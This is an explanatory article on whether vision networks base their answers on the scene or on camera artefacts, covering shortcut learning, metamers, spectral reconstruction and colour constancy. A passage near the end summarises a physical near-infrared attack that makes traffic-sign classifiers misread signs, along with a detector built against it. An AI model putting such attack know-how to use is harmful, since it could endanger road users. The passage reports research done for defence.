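# Do vision models rely on the scene or on the sensor?

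## What does it mean for a vision model to rely on the scene or on the sensor?

A vision model is a program, almost always a trained neural network, that takes in an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of an object, the distance to a wall or the outline of a tumour. Its builders usually want the answer to depend on scene properties, meaning facts about what was in front of the camera, such as the class of an object, the reflectance of a surface or the depth of a point. But the model receives only a grid of numbers produced by a lens, a sensor and software. Each of these adds regularities of its own to the numbers, called sensor artefacts. A model can base its answers on scene properties, sensor artefacts or both, and in any of these cases it can score highly on pictures from familiar cameras.

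### From the light source to the saved file

Light from a lamp or the sun is a mixture of wavelengths, and a surface reflects some of them more strongly than others. The light that travels to the camera is the product of the incoming light and the surface's reflectance at each wavelength, so a white wall in orange evening light can send out much the same light as an orange wall at noon. In *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2019) first compute this product for simulated streets. They then use a model of the lens to find the light that falls on the sensor, and finally convert that light into pixel voltages and digital values.

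An ideal lens would bring all the light from one point of the scene to one point on the sensor. Real glass bends blue light more than red, which causes chromatic aberration, where the colours focus at different depths or land at slightly different distances from the centre of the frame. According to the draft textbook chapter *Aberrations and optical challenges*, the mismatch in position produces coloured fringes, with red on one side of a dark line and blue on the other, that are absent at the centre and widest in the corners. The corners are also darker than the centre, which is called vignetting. Even in a perfect lens, the strength of light arriving at an angle θ falls to cos⁴θ of its straight-on value, so at 30 degrees only about 56% remains. Straight lines near the edge of the frame may also bow outward or inward.

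A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes, which turn light into electric charge but don't distinguish between wavelengths. Manufacturers therefore put a red, green or blue filter over each photodiode, usually in a repeating mosaic called the Bayer pattern. Each photodiode then records a single number, the total light that passed through its filter. The sensor's spectral response is how strongly each colour channel reacts to each wavelength, and Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mobile Computational Photography* that it is specific to the make and model. Two cameras of different models aimed at the same red jacket thus record different raw numbers before any software has run.

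The readings are also noisy. Light arrives as separate photons, so the count fluctuates even under a constant lamp (by about 10 when the average is 100, and by about 100 when it is 10,000), and the electronics add more noise. The problem is worse in phones than in large cameras. A phone sensor has about a fortieth of the area of a full-frame one, by the dimensions that Delbracio and colleagues give, so it collects less light and the phone has to amplify the signal more, along with its noise. The ISO setting controls this amplification. Sensors also have a fixed kind of noise. Pixels differ slightly in how efficiently they convert light, so each sensor multiplies every picture by the same faint pattern, which differs even between two cameras of the same model.

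A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, then turns the raw readings into a photograph. The order of the steps varies somewhat between makers. In the pipeline that Delbracio and colleagues describe, the chip first subtracts the small positive value that the sensor outputs in total darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners. Demosaicing comes next. Each pixel has only one of its three colour values, so the chip interpolates the other two from nearby pixels. Two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are therefore estimates. Interpolation creates a repeating pattern of correlations between neighbouring pixels, and crude methods leave zipper-like patterns and false colours along edges.

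White balance divides each colour channel by the camera's estimate of the light's colour so that grey objects look grey. If the estimate is off, a tint remains. A 3×3 matrix converts the sensor's own colour values into standard ones, and a tone curve reduces the 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels of the raw reading to as few as 256. Manufacturers also adjust the look of the image to their own preferences at this stage. Some sell the same camera with different colour settings in different regions, with slightly more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Noise reduction smooths fine texture, sometimes to the point of blur, and sharpening exaggerates the remaining detail and can add thin halos around edges.

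The last step is compression, typically to JPEG. The encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of cosine patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds off the weights of those patterns, the fine ones most severely. This rounding makes the block borders visible at low quality and leaves statistical marks even at high quality. Phones complicate the process by merging several exposures into one picture. HDR+, the method in Google's Nexus and Pixel phones, combines two to eight frames tile by tile, and the remaining noise can be stronger in some parts of the picture than in others.

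Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, sort the causes of such marks into two groups. Acquisition parameters (camera model, exposure, aperture, ISO and focal length) are fixed when the image is captured. Processing parameters (JPEG quality, sharpening and resizing) can be changed afterwards. A camera trace is the pixel-level signal that either kind of parameter leaves in an image. Many traces are invisible to people, so someone looking through a dataset for unwanted cues will not find them.

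Mercader-Perez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What's Real*, a work on galaxy images from two telescopes, put the whole chain in one line: an observation is a function of signal and instrument, plus noise. With *x* for the image, *s* for the scene, *c* for the camera and its settings, and *n* for noise,

$$x = f(s, c) + n.$$

The plus sign is a simplification for a saved photograph, because the tone curve, noise reduction and sharpening also change the noise. The noise that remains depends on the camera.

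More importantly, the formula combines *s* and *c* in *f*. No one can remove the camera's effect by subtracting a fixed layer from the picture, because that effect depends on the scene. Automatic white balance estimates the light from the picture itself, so a large red curtain at the edge of the frame can shift the recorded colour of a face in the middle. The camera sets its ISO partly by the brightness of the scene, so strong noise reflects the equipment but also suggests that the room was dark.

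### Shortcut, encoding and reliance

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard account of how a model can be right for the wrong reason. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but was reduced to guessing when the positions no longer matched, because it had learned location instead of shape. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Testing on more data of the same kind can't reveal a shortcut, because the cue still works there. A distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the model meets in use, can reveal it.

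If certain cameras or settings correlate with certain labels, a model could use the traces they leave in images as a shortcut to predict the label, though it may not.

*Encoding* means that information about the camera can be read out of a model's internal features. Researchers usually test for it with a linear probe. They run images through an encoder (a trained network that turns an image into a vector of features) and, without changing the encoder, train a linear classifier to predict something like the camera's manufacturer from the vector. If the classifier beats chance on new images, the features contain the information.

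*Reliance* means that the model's answer changes when the camera trace changes and the scene does not. A probe cannot establish this, because the model's later layers may not use a feature that the probe easily detects. Testing for reliance requires an intervention, such as saving the same photograph again at a different JPEG quality or photographing the same object with another camera. It is safer to infer from reliance that a probe will find camera information, because a model whose answers follow the camera must carry that information somewhere. However, a linear probe may miss it because of the form it takes or the layer it is in.

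### Two birds and two cameras

Suppose a club has 1,000 photographs, half of herons and half of sparrows. Members usually photograph herons at the marsh with a large camera and a long lens, and sparrows in the garden with a phone, so 95% of the heron pictures come from the large camera and 95% of the sparrow pictures come from the phone. The bird is easy to see in 60% of the pictures and distant or half hidden in the other 40%, regardless of the species or camera. We can now compare three classifiers.

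The first model uses only the camera trace and answers "heron" for every picture from the large camera. It is right 95% of the time. The second uses only the bird. It is right on all the plain pictures, which make up 60% of the total, and on three quarters of the difficult ones, for an overall accuracy of 90%. The third uses the bird in the plain pictures and the camera trace in the difficult ones. It is right on all of the plain 60% and on 95% of the remaining 40%, for an overall accuracy of 98%.

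| Classifier | Accuracy, usual pairing | Accuracy, no pairing | Accuracy, pairing reversed | Answers that change if the other camera takes the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 95% | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| Bird only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Bird if plain, otherwise camera | 98% | 80% | 62% | 40% |

On new pictures from the same club, the classifier that uses only the bird is the least accurate. Training that rewards only accuracy would favour the classifier that uses both the bird and the camera. The club members then swap equipment, so that 95% of the herons come from the phone, and the accuracy of the camera-only classifier drops to 5%, far below chance. The classifier that uses both is the more realistic danger. Its accuracy is 62%, still above chance, and someone who saw only that figure might blame harder pictures or poor light.

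The last column measures reliance directly, and it can show reliance that accuracy misses. Suppose each camera took half the pictures of each species, and every picture is replaced with one of the same bird from the other camera. The blend still scores 80%, because as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. But 40% of its answers have changed, even though the birds are the same.

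Testing whether a network encodes the camera would not distinguish these cases. The network behind the classifier that uses only the bird might well contain a feature that tracks the camera perfectly but has a weight of zero in the final step. A probe would find that feature, but the value in the last column would still be 0%.

The example is invented, but *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, with JPEG settings instead of cameras and the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection instead of two birds. Strengthening the correlation between JPEG settings and classes raised accuracy on test images that kept the pairing. Accuracy on the original test images fell once the correlation was strong.

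### Three sets of things that count as the same

Much of the argument about scene and sensor is over which inputs a system treats as the same. A set of such inputs is an equivalence class, and there are three to distinguish.

Holding the scene *s* fixed and varying the sensor *c* produces different images of the same heron. A model that relies on the scene should give the same answer for all of them. If it doesn't, camera traces are the suspected cause. Ramos and colleagues built a collection of such image sets by photographing 730 objects and scenes with both a recent smartphone and an older digital camera. Mercader-Perez and colleagues used images of about 100,000 galaxies that two surveys had both recorded.

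But a changed answer does not prove that the model used a shortcut, because one camera may have recorded less information. Liu and colleagues tested an object detector on simulated street scenes from two cameras that differed only in pixel size, 3 or 6 micrometres. The detector did equally well with both up to about 40 metres. Beyond that, it did slightly worse with the larger pixels. The smaller pixels let it reach the same accuracy about 5 metres further away. A distant pedestrian covers fewer large pixels than small ones, and this alone could explain the gap. So a model should be expected to give the same answer only when both images contain the information needed to answer the question.

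Different scenes can produce the same reading *f*(*s*, *c*) even when *c* is fixed. A toy car close to the lens and a real car further away can fill the same pixels. Different light spectra can also give identical readings in a given sensor, in which case they are called sensor metamers. No model can distinguish such scenes from that reading alone, however much data it was trained on, because the reading doesn't contain the difference. These cases show a limit of the measurement, and any model that reports one of the possible scenes as certain is overconfident.

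A model can still guess well. Wandell (2025), in *Foundations of Image Systems Engineering*, traces the idea to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who held that people see whatever objects would have to be there to produce the impression on the eye. When several different objects could produce the same impression, something other than the image has to settle the choice, such as experience of which scenes are common. Full-sized cars are more common on roads than toy ones, so a model that has learned this will usually be right, even if it has measured nothing that distinguishes the two.

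A vision model can discard a difference that the sensor recorded. Model metamers are different images that produce nearly identical activations at a chosen layer of a given model. A heron classifier should represent thousands of heron pictures almost identically by its last layer, but doing this is a fault when the images differ in something the task depends on, such as when people see a heron in one and meaningless texture in the other. Such a pair shows that the model's heron category is based on something other than what people mean by "heron".

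In the club's collection, the classifier that uses only the camera makes two of these errors. It gives different answers for the same heron when it is photographed with two different cameras, and it gives the same answer for a heron and a sparrow photographed with the same camera. The toy car is a different sort of problem that only a further measurement would solve, such as another viewpoint, another sensor or a known distance.

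### When an artefact is evidence

Whether a camera trace is a nuisance depends on the task. Coloured fringes in the corner of a photograph are noise for a bird classifier, but they are evidence for a forensic analyst checking whether someone pasted the bird in, because the fringes of a genuine photograph should fit a single lens across the whole frame. The faint fixed pattern of a sensor is useless for naming species but very useful for matching a picture to the individual camera that took it, a task in which the bird is a distraction. Geirhos and colleagues write more generally that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

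The same features can serve both purposes. Stojnić and colleagues find that sensitivity to camera traces partly explains why some encoders are good at telling generated images from real photographs. Mercader-Perez and colleagues trained one part of their model to represent galaxies and another to represent the instrument, then used each part to find the most unusual examples. The galaxy part picked out mergers and disturbed galaxies, which would interest an astronomer, while the instrument part picked out saturated pixels, bands and noise, which are more useful to whoever maintains the telescope.

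Some cues depend on both the scene and the sensor. Wide-aperture blur is produced by the lens, but its strength depends on how far an object is from the plane of focus, so it can help a model estimate depth. Phones have small fixed apertures that produce little of this blur, and most now add it to portraits in software. A model that infers depth from blur in those pictures is relying on the phone's estimate of depth, including any errors in it.

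## What can a camera image never reveal about a scene?

It is hard to work out what a picture doesn't tell us about depth, as with the toy car and the real one, because the set of scenes that fit the picture depends on everything in view. Colour is simpler because we can specify exactly which part of the incoming light a camera discards. Researchers have tested how neural networks deal with the missing part.

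### What three numbers keep of a spectrum

A spectrum gives the strength of light at each wavelength. Researchers usually divide the visible range, from 400 to 700 nanometres, into 31 bands, and a colour camera reduces those 31 numbers to three at each point. For each channel, it weights the light in every band by the channel's sensitivity to that band and adds up the results. Fu, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction*, write this for a whole image as

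$$\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{X}\mathbf{Q}.$$

**X** has a row for each pixel and a column for each band, **Q** holds the spectral response of the three channels, and **Y** contains the three colour values of each pixel. The equation leaves out noise and all later processing.

Suppose light has only four bands, b1 to b4, and a camera's blue channel records b1, its green channel b2 and its red channel b3 + b4. The spectra (2, 3, 4, 1) and (2, 3, 1, 4) both give the reading (2, 3, 5), so they are sensor metamers. The reading contains only the total of b3 and b4, so it can't reveal how the red light was divided between them.

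The difference between the two spectra is (0, 0, 3, −3), and the camera's response to this difference is zero. All the changes that produce no response make up the null space of **Q**, and adding any of them to a spectrum doesn't change the picture. The null space has one dimension in this example, and 28 with 31 bands and three channels. Using finer bands doesn't help, because a real spectrum is continuous and, as *Conditions for well-posed color recovery in scattering media* (2026) points out, no finite number of channels can recover it perfectly.

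What the camera keeps is just as definite. Any spectrum **S** splits into two parts:

$$\mathbf{S} = \mathbf{S}^* + \mathbf{B}, \qquad \mathbf{S}^* = \mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{Q}^T\mathbf{Q})^{-1}\mathbf{Q}^T\mathbf{S}.$$

**S\*** is the fundamental metamer, which anyone who knows **Q** can calculate from the reading. **B** is the metameric black, the part in the null space, which contributes nothing to any channel. Both of our spectra have the fundamental metamer (2, 3, 2.5, 2.5), because the reading fixes the red total at 5 and the formula divides it evenly. **B** is (0, 0, 1.5, −1.5) for the first spectrum and (0, 0, −1.5, 1.5) for the second.

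To make new metamers from a measured spectrum, Fu and colleagues multiply its metameric black by a factor α:

$$\mathbf{S}' = \mathbf{S}^* + \alpha\mathbf{B}.$$

The results below start from (2, 3, 4, 1). The last column is for a second camera, whose red channel records b3 + 2·b4.

| α | Spectrum | First camera (blue, green, red) | Second camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 3, 4, 1) | (2, 3, 5) | (2, 3, 6) |
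| 0 | (2, 3, 2.5, 2.5) | (2, 3, 5) | (2, 3, 7.5) |
| −1 | (2, 3, 1, 4) | (2, 3, 5) | (2, 3, 9) |
| 2 | (2, 3, 5.5, −0.5) | (2, 3, 5) | (2, 3, 4.5) |
| 2, clipped | (2, 3, 5.5, 0) | (2, 3, 5.5) | (2, 3, 5.5) |

At α = 2 the fourth band is negative, which is impossible for light. We can clip negative values to zero and recalculate the colour, but clipping raises the red reading from 5 to 5.5, so the new spectrum is no longer an exact metamer. In the data of Fu and colleagues, 32.9% of the generated metamers still matched exactly. The rest had an average match score of 75.8 decibels, or an error of roughly 0.00016 of the full brightness range. One step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004 of that range, so clipping cannot explain the large failures described below.

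Light cannot be negative, which also limits how many spectra can produce the same reading. If the red channel in the example reads zero, both of its bands must be zero. *Differentiating Biological Colours with Few and Many Sensors* found a similar pattern with real colour samples. Every RGB reading was compatible with a set of reflectance spectra, but the set shrank exponentially with distance from mid-grey, so a dull grey-brown surface has far more possible spectra than a vivid red one. By the fitted curve, moving half the length of the colour scale away from grey cuts the number by a factor of about 11, although the uncertainty on that rate is wide.

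### Another camera or another lamp

Two lights are metamers only with respect to a particular sensor. The second camera in the table gives 6 and 9 for the two spectra that the first cannot distinguish, but it has metamers of its own. It reads 6 in red for both (2, 3, 4, 1) and (2, 3, 2, 2), while the first camera reads 5 and 4. Together, the two cameras determine all four bands, because the difference between their red readings is b4.

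The same applies to eyes. Weiss and Springer (2026), in *What Color is the Sky?*, calculated which single wavelength, mixed with white light if necessary, would look the same as the daytime sky to different species. Skylight is a broad mixture of wavelengths, but to human eyes, white light mixed with pure blue light at about 479 nanometres matches it. The best match is 395 nanometres for a honeybee, 409 for a gecko and 473 for a dog. For randomly generated sets of three receptors, the best match could be as long as 580 nanometres, which people see as yellow.

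Changing the lamp can have the same effect as changing the camera, which is why two fabrics can match in a shop but not outdoors. Suppose our two spectra come from two surfaces under a lamp that is equally strong in all bands. If a second lamp emits half as much light in the fourth band, the surfaces reflect (2, 3, 4, 0.5) and (2, 3, 1, 2) under it, and the first camera reads 4.5 and 3 in red.

Metamers can occur under any light, but *Off the Planckian Locus* (2025) notes that they are more common under narrow-band lighting, because a surface can reflect only the wavelengths that reach it. Under a lamp that emits a single wavelength, surfaces differ only in brightness. White balance and related corrections can't separate metamers, because their colour values are already identical in the image.

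### Seventeen networks that reconstruct spectra

Hyperspectral cameras measure many narrow bands instead of three broad ones. They can help distinguish blood from red paint, or plastic leaves from living ones, but they are expensive and many scan the scene slowly. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reconstruct the full spectrum of each pixel from an ordinary RGB picture, and the public NTIRE competitions have compared the results. By the argument above, the task has no unique solution, yet the networks score very well. Fu and colleagues investigated why, using 17 networks with published code.

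Their most informative measure is the spectral angle, which is the angle between two spectra treated as arrows. It depends on the shape of the spectra but not on their overall brightness. Our two metamers are about 46 degrees apart. On the images from the 2022 competition, the leading network, MST++, had an average error of 0.084 radians, or about 5 degrees.

An older photograph of one real and one artificial red pepper suggests that this figure is too optimistic. Two points on the peppers have the RGB values (86, 21, 10) and (86, 21, 8), but their measured spectra differ substantially at the red end. MST++ predicted almost the same spectrum for both points, and both predictions were wrong. The sensor recorded a difference of two levels in the blue channel, but noise can easily hide a difference that small. In practice, a camera therefore confuses more spectra than just the exact metamers.

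Fu and colleagues first checked whether the training data were too uniform. The main collection, ARAD1K, has 1,000 scenes, which is small for an image dataset. Even so, when they trained MST++ on half of the training images, its spectral angle error stayed at 0.086, and the error of a related network, MST-L, fell slightly from 0.084 to 0.080. Other error measures got worse, but the shape of the predicted spectra barely depended on the missing scenes. This suggests that the omitted half contained few kinds of spectrum that the other half lacked.

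Fu and colleagues then changed the processing but not the scenes, by generating new RGB images from the same spectral data with no noise and a JPEG quality of 65. The competition's organisers had kept their own noise and JPEG settings secret. On the new images, MST++'s average relative error rose from 0.170 to 0.460. The error rose for all 17 networks, though for one of them only from 0.376 to 0.397. With lossless files instead of JPEGs, MST++'s error was 0.362, still higher than with the competition's images. MST++ therefore relied partly on the processing, because a lossless image contains more of the scene than a compressed one, and a model that relied only on the scene should not have done worse with it.

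The size of the effect is less certain. MST++'s spectral angle error increased only from 0.084 to 0.094 with the new JPEGs and to 0.087 with the lossless files, so most of the added error is in the brightness of the predicted spectra rather than their shape. Some of it could come from an undisclosed difference in how the organisers scaled the images, because nobody outside the competition could reproduce the originals exactly. Adding moderate noise and realistic lens blur raised the angle error to 0.118. Fu and colleagues describe this as a further drop in performance, but the relative error fell to 0.312.

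Changing the dataset reduced accuracy more. MST++ had an angle error of 0.061 on the KAUST dataset when trained on other KAUST scenes, and 0.370 when trained on ARAD1K. On the ICVL dataset, the corresponding errors were 0.024 and 0.110. (The supplement lists 0.924 for what appears to be the same ICVL test, but 0.110 is in line with the other networks' results.) The paper attributes such failures to both the scenes and the recording devices, but its description of the datasets suggests that the scenes matter more. The same model of hyperspectral camera recorded ARAD1K and KAUST, yet the network trained on ARAD1K did better on ICVL, which was recorded with a different camera model.

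The hardest test replaced every spectrum in the validation images with its fundamental metamer (α = 0). The RGB pictures stayed almost the same, and so did the networks' predictions, but the correct answers were now different. MST-L's angle error rose from 0.118 to 0.579 radians, or from about 7 to 33 degrees. The other networks had similar errors on the metamers, between 0.547 and 0.594. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a more common measure, hardly reflected the failure, falling only from 28.0 to 25.9 decibels for MST-L. The relative error, at about 51, exaggerated it, because dividing by a nearly dark band produces enormous numbers.

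The MST++ row of these results contains a mistake. Two of its values for the unaltered spectra, an angle error of 0.084 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 33.8 decibels, are for the original competition images. The other two values in the row are for the images used in this test, which had noise and lens blur. The matching figures for those images, given elsewhere in the paper, are 0.118 and 28.4 decibels. With this correction, MST++'s angle error grows about fivefold on metamers instead of sevenfold, much like that of the other networks.

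The test is also deliberately unnatural. Apart from the clipping, a fundamental metamer is a blend of the camera's own three sensitivity curves, and few real materials have such a spectrum. The result shows how the networks behave when the camera's reading conflicts with the usual statistics of scenes, but not how often that happens.

### Why training on metamers is not enough

Fu and colleagues tried adding metamers to the training data, which they call metameric augmentation. They retrained the networks once with the original spectra and their fundamental metamers, and once with metamers generated from random values of α between −1 and 2. They then tested on equal numbers of originals and fundamental metamers. MST-L had an angle error of 0.081 with no metamers in training or testing. With metamers in both, the error was 0.289 after the first kind of training and 0.258 after the second.

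The network could not have done much better, because a network of this type gives only one answer for each input. If two spectra produce the same picture, the network's errors on the two must add up to at least the angle between them. In the four-band example this angle is 46 degrees, so the best possible average error is 23 degrees, which the network can reach by answering (2, 3, 2.5, 2.5) every time. Training on both spectra only moves the answer from one of them to a compromise between the two. The error of 0.289 is half of the 0.579 that MST-L had on metamers before retraining, although the image conditions differed and the exact match may be a coincidence.

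The picture itself has to differ before training can help. Chromatic aberration, which can also act as a shortcut in training, makes it differ. The lens blurs each wavelength by a different amount, so Fu and colleagues replace the first equation with

$$\mathbf{Z} = \mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{X})\mathbf{Q},$$

where **A** describes the blur in each band and "diag" keeps each band paired with its own blur. The lens now acts on the spectrum before the sensor adds the bands together.

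In the four-band example, suppose the lens shifts half of the light in b4 one pixel to the right and leaves the other bands alone. A small dot with the spectrum (2, 3, 4, 1) on a black background then gives a red reading of 4.5 at its own pixel and 0.5 at the next. A dot with the spectrum (2, 3, 1, 4) gives 3 and 2. The picture is slightly less sharp, but the two spectra are no longer metamers. But in the middle of a large, even surface, each pixel gains as much light from its left neighbour as it loses to its right one, so both spectra read 5 again. This kind of blur therefore helps distinguish the spectra at edges and in texture, but not within a smooth patch, unless the network can carry evidence inward from the border.

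Fu and colleagues simulated a conventional 50 mm lens whose design keeps aberrations small. The table gives MST++'s angle errors on three datasets after metameric augmentation.

| Metamers and lens | CAVE | ICVL | KAUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed metamers, no aberration | 0.251 | 0.028 | 0.212 |
| Fixed metamers, aberration | 0.135 | 0.077 | 0.113 |
| Random metamers, no aberration | 0.380 | 0.240 | 0.221 |
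| Random metamers, aberration | 0.167 | 0.085 | 0.113 |

Aberration reduces the error in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, which uses fixed metamers on ICVL, it appears to almost triple the error, contradicting the paper's statement that the advantage holds for all datasets. The error listed without aberration, 0.028, is probably a mistake. Elsewhere, the paper reports 0.229 for MST++ on ICVL with fixed metamers and no aberration, and 0.027 with no metamers, so the 0.028 probably came from the easier test. If the true figure is near 0.229, aberration reduces the error in this case too, but the evidence is unclear until a correction appears.

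Neither blur nor metamers are enough alone. A network trained on blurred images without metamers fails because its training doesn't reward using the coloured fringes. A network trained on metamers without blur improves slightly. Learning to compromise between the possible spectra seems to explain this improvement better than Fu and colleagues' suggestion that noise creates small differences between the paired pictures, since random noise carries no information about which spectrum is present.

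Combining lens fringes with augmentation can also increase error. When MST-L was trained on ARAD1K and tested on the other datasets, the combination lowered its angle error on KAUST from 0.512 to 0.247 for ordinary spectra and from 0.775 to 0.073 for metamers, but raised its error on the ordinary spectra of ICVL from 0.090 to 0.164. Lens fringes are a weak substitute for deliberate encoding. With the same augmentation, an instrument designed to encode spectral information by combining a patterned mask with a dispersing element had an error of only 0.046 on those ICVL spectra.

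### How good can a guess be?

The networks' competition scores are still real, and they may come from learning which spectra are common and using the rest of the picture to choose among them. For example, if a pixel is part of a leaf, the spectrum of chlorophyll is a good guess.

Cogo, Buzzelli and colleagues (2026), in *DualSpec*, report how much neighbouring pixels help. On ordinary RGB images from ARAD1K, a network that handled each pixel separately had a mean angle error of 7.89 degrees. A network that also used neighbouring pixels had an error of 5.28 degrees, a third less, although both had the same three numbers at each pixel. Context helped much less on difficult images: the error that only the worst 5% of images exceeded fell by about a tenth, from 21.05 to 18.98 degrees.

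Bayes' rule shows why a better model can't remove the problem. The odds of one spectrum against another after seeing the picture are the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how many times more likely the first spectrum is to produce that picture. Exact metamers are equally likely to produce it, so the second factor is 1 and the odds don't change. If (2, 3, 4, 1) is 99 times as common as (2, 3, 1, 4) in scenes of this kind, a model that always answers (2, 3, 4, 1) will be right 99% of the time but wrong about every instance of the rarer spectrum. Taking another photograph with the same camera and lamp wouldn't change the odds either.

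Whether this matters depends partly on how rare metamers are. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* compared about 203 million pairs of natural surfaces in simulations of human vision. For people with normal colour vision, about 6 pairs in 100,000 were too close in colour to tell apart. Metamers were rarer still in real surroundings, where light of different colours arrives from different directions. With one fewer receptor type, matches were 14 to 21 times as common. A camera whose sensitivities differ from the eye's would have a different rate, but the rarity of metamers explains how a network can do well on everyday scenes without ever resolving one.

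A low rate per pair can still produce many matches, since the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of surfaces. A thousand surfaces drawn from the same collection would form about 500,000 pairs, of which some 31 would match. People also use spectral imaging because two things already look alike, as with a vein under skin or a face and a mask of it, and rarely for random pairs. Fu and colleagues object to using context in such cases, because the point of measuring the spectrum is to find out what the object is. A model that recognises a face and then fills in the spectrum of skin would give a mask that spectrum too.

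Specialised knowledge narrows the choice but does not remove this difficulty. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PHASE*, adapted networks from images of objects to images of human skin, and steered them towards spectra that are plausible for living tissue. With labels for only 1.5% of the skin data, this method beat the strongest competing methods on two transfer tests. It excludes spectra that no skin could have, but two physiological states can both be plausible and look the same in RGB, and a diagnosis has to tell them apart.

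A model could at least indicate how uncertain its estimate is. In *Uncertainty Quantification in HSI Reconstruction using Physics-Aware Diffusion Priors and Optics-Encoded Measurements*, Romero, Fu and colleagues (2025) first trained MST++ to give a range for each band as well as a best estimate. In their example of a metameric pair imaged without lens aberrations, the range covered one spectrum but excluded the other, so they described the network as "confidently wrong" about the second. With aberrations, it predicted both spectra correctly and gave reasonable ranges.

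Romero and colleagues propose instead to generate many complete spectra that all fit the picture, and to use the spread among them as the uncertainty. A wide spread in the red bands, for example, would mean that those bands are unreliable. The method uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic examples by removing noise step by step. The model learns which spectra are possible from its training data. If those data contain no metamers, which are different spectra that the camera records as the same color, the generated spectra may all be similar and wrong. Romero and colleagues therefore add artificial metamers to the training set, and the reliability of the uncertainty estimate depends on how well they chose them.

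### Measuring more than three numbers

Taking more measurements is a more direct solution. Cogo and colleagues place a different colour filter in front of each of two ordinary cameras, which gives six readings per point. They optimise the filters together with the network that will interpret the pictures, rather than choosing them from a catalogue. MST++'s mean error fell from 5.35 degrees with one unfiltered camera to 1.93 degrees with the pair. Its error on the worst 5% of images, which context had barely changed, fell from 18.11 to 3.59 degrees.

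The network that handles pixels separately provides the clearest evidence that the improvement comes from the added measurements. With six readings, its error was 4.73 degrees, lower than that of either context-using network with three. Six numbers still cannot determine 31, so metamers remain, but there are fewer of them, and the network has less to infer. These tests simulated the filters and cameras from hyperspectral recordings. The filters appear feasible to manufacture, with almost no loss of accuracy for MST++ after further training, but their performance on a physical pair of cameras has not yet been shown.

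Reutsky, Vladimirov and colleagues (2025) tested real hardware in *Filter-Enhanced Smartphone Hyperspectral Imaging*. They put filters over two of a phone's three rear cameras, which gave nine colour channels, and photographed 155 scenes alongside a hyperspectral camera. The three lenses view a scene from slightly different positions, so the network also has to align the pictures. The full system's error was about 29% smaller (2.92 decibels) than that of the best single-image method. *Design considerations for the enhancement of human color vision* applied the same principle to eyes and calculated that wearing a different filter over each eye reduces the number of spectra that look alike.

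Controlling the light is another option. *Lumosaic* (2026) combines changing light with a sensor whose pixels are exposed in a coded pattern. It recovers clearly different spectra from two colour targets that look identical in an ordinary picture, and it can also record moving scenes. However, Cogo and colleagues point out that such methods need lighting synchronised with the camera, which mostly limits them to controlled indoor settings.

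### Light that a camera records and people cannot see

The human eye also has a null space, which differs from a camera's. A fifth band, b5, added to the four-band example can represent near-infrared light, just beyond visible red. The eye gives b5 a weight of practically zero, but a silicon sensor without an infrared filter responds to it, most strongly in the red channel. Two road signs that differ only in b5 are therefore metamers for a driver, while a car camera with this sensor records them as different colours.

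Many consumer cameras have a filter that blocks near-infrared light. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) explains that carmakers often leave it out because it adds cost, reduces performance in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect. Infrared sensitivity helps a car at night, but it also lets someone alter what the camera records without making a change that a passer-by would notice.

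Zimmer and colleagues showed that near-infrared light on a traffic sign can make a recognition model assign the sign to the wrong class. An attacker can even choose the class, for instance making the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In physical tests across various distances, angles and lighting conditions, and with a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h, the highest success rate was 100%. The tests assumed a camera without an infrared filter and a car that relies on vision alone. This error is the opposite of the one with the peppers, because the sign's shape and visible colours stay the same while the model's answer changes due to a difference unrelated to the sign's meaning.

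Existing defences did little against this, so Zimmer and colleagues developed a detector for traffic signs with such infrared disturbances. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, reached 99%. An infrared filter would block the light before it reached the sensor, but it would also worsen vision in the dark. Some newer sensors may avoid this trade-off, since their makers promise accurate colours by day and infrared sensitivity at night.

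## What evidence is there that models represent the scene itself?

If a model represents the scene, its answer should stay the same when the pixels change for reasons unrelated to the question. Colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour under different lights, is a good test. For example, to tell a white wall in orange light from an orange wall at noon, a model must use the rest of the picture to work out the colour of the light.

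### Naming surfaces under changing light

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, trained networks on computer-generated pictures of a simple room with an object floating in it. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and one of 1,600 standard surface colours (Munsell chips), and the light had one of 279 natural spectra. Six coloured patches on the back wall were made of the same materials in every picture. The network had to name the object's chip. The object's own pixels weren't enough to identify the chip, because the lights varied in colour with a standard deviation of 8.55 units on a perceptual scale, while neighbouring chips were typically only 7.3 units apart.

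Flachot and colleagues then tested the networks under four new lights, two of them outside the range used in training. The main network, DeepCC, had a median accuracy of 80% across chips and lights, where random guessing would give 0.06%. A network of the same design trained under a single light had a median accuracy of 0%, although it had scored 86% on new pictures under the light used in its training.

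To measure how well a network allows for the light, they compared its error with the colour shift that the light causes:

$$\text{constancy} = 1 - \frac{\text{error in the named colour}}{\text{shift caused by the light}}.$$

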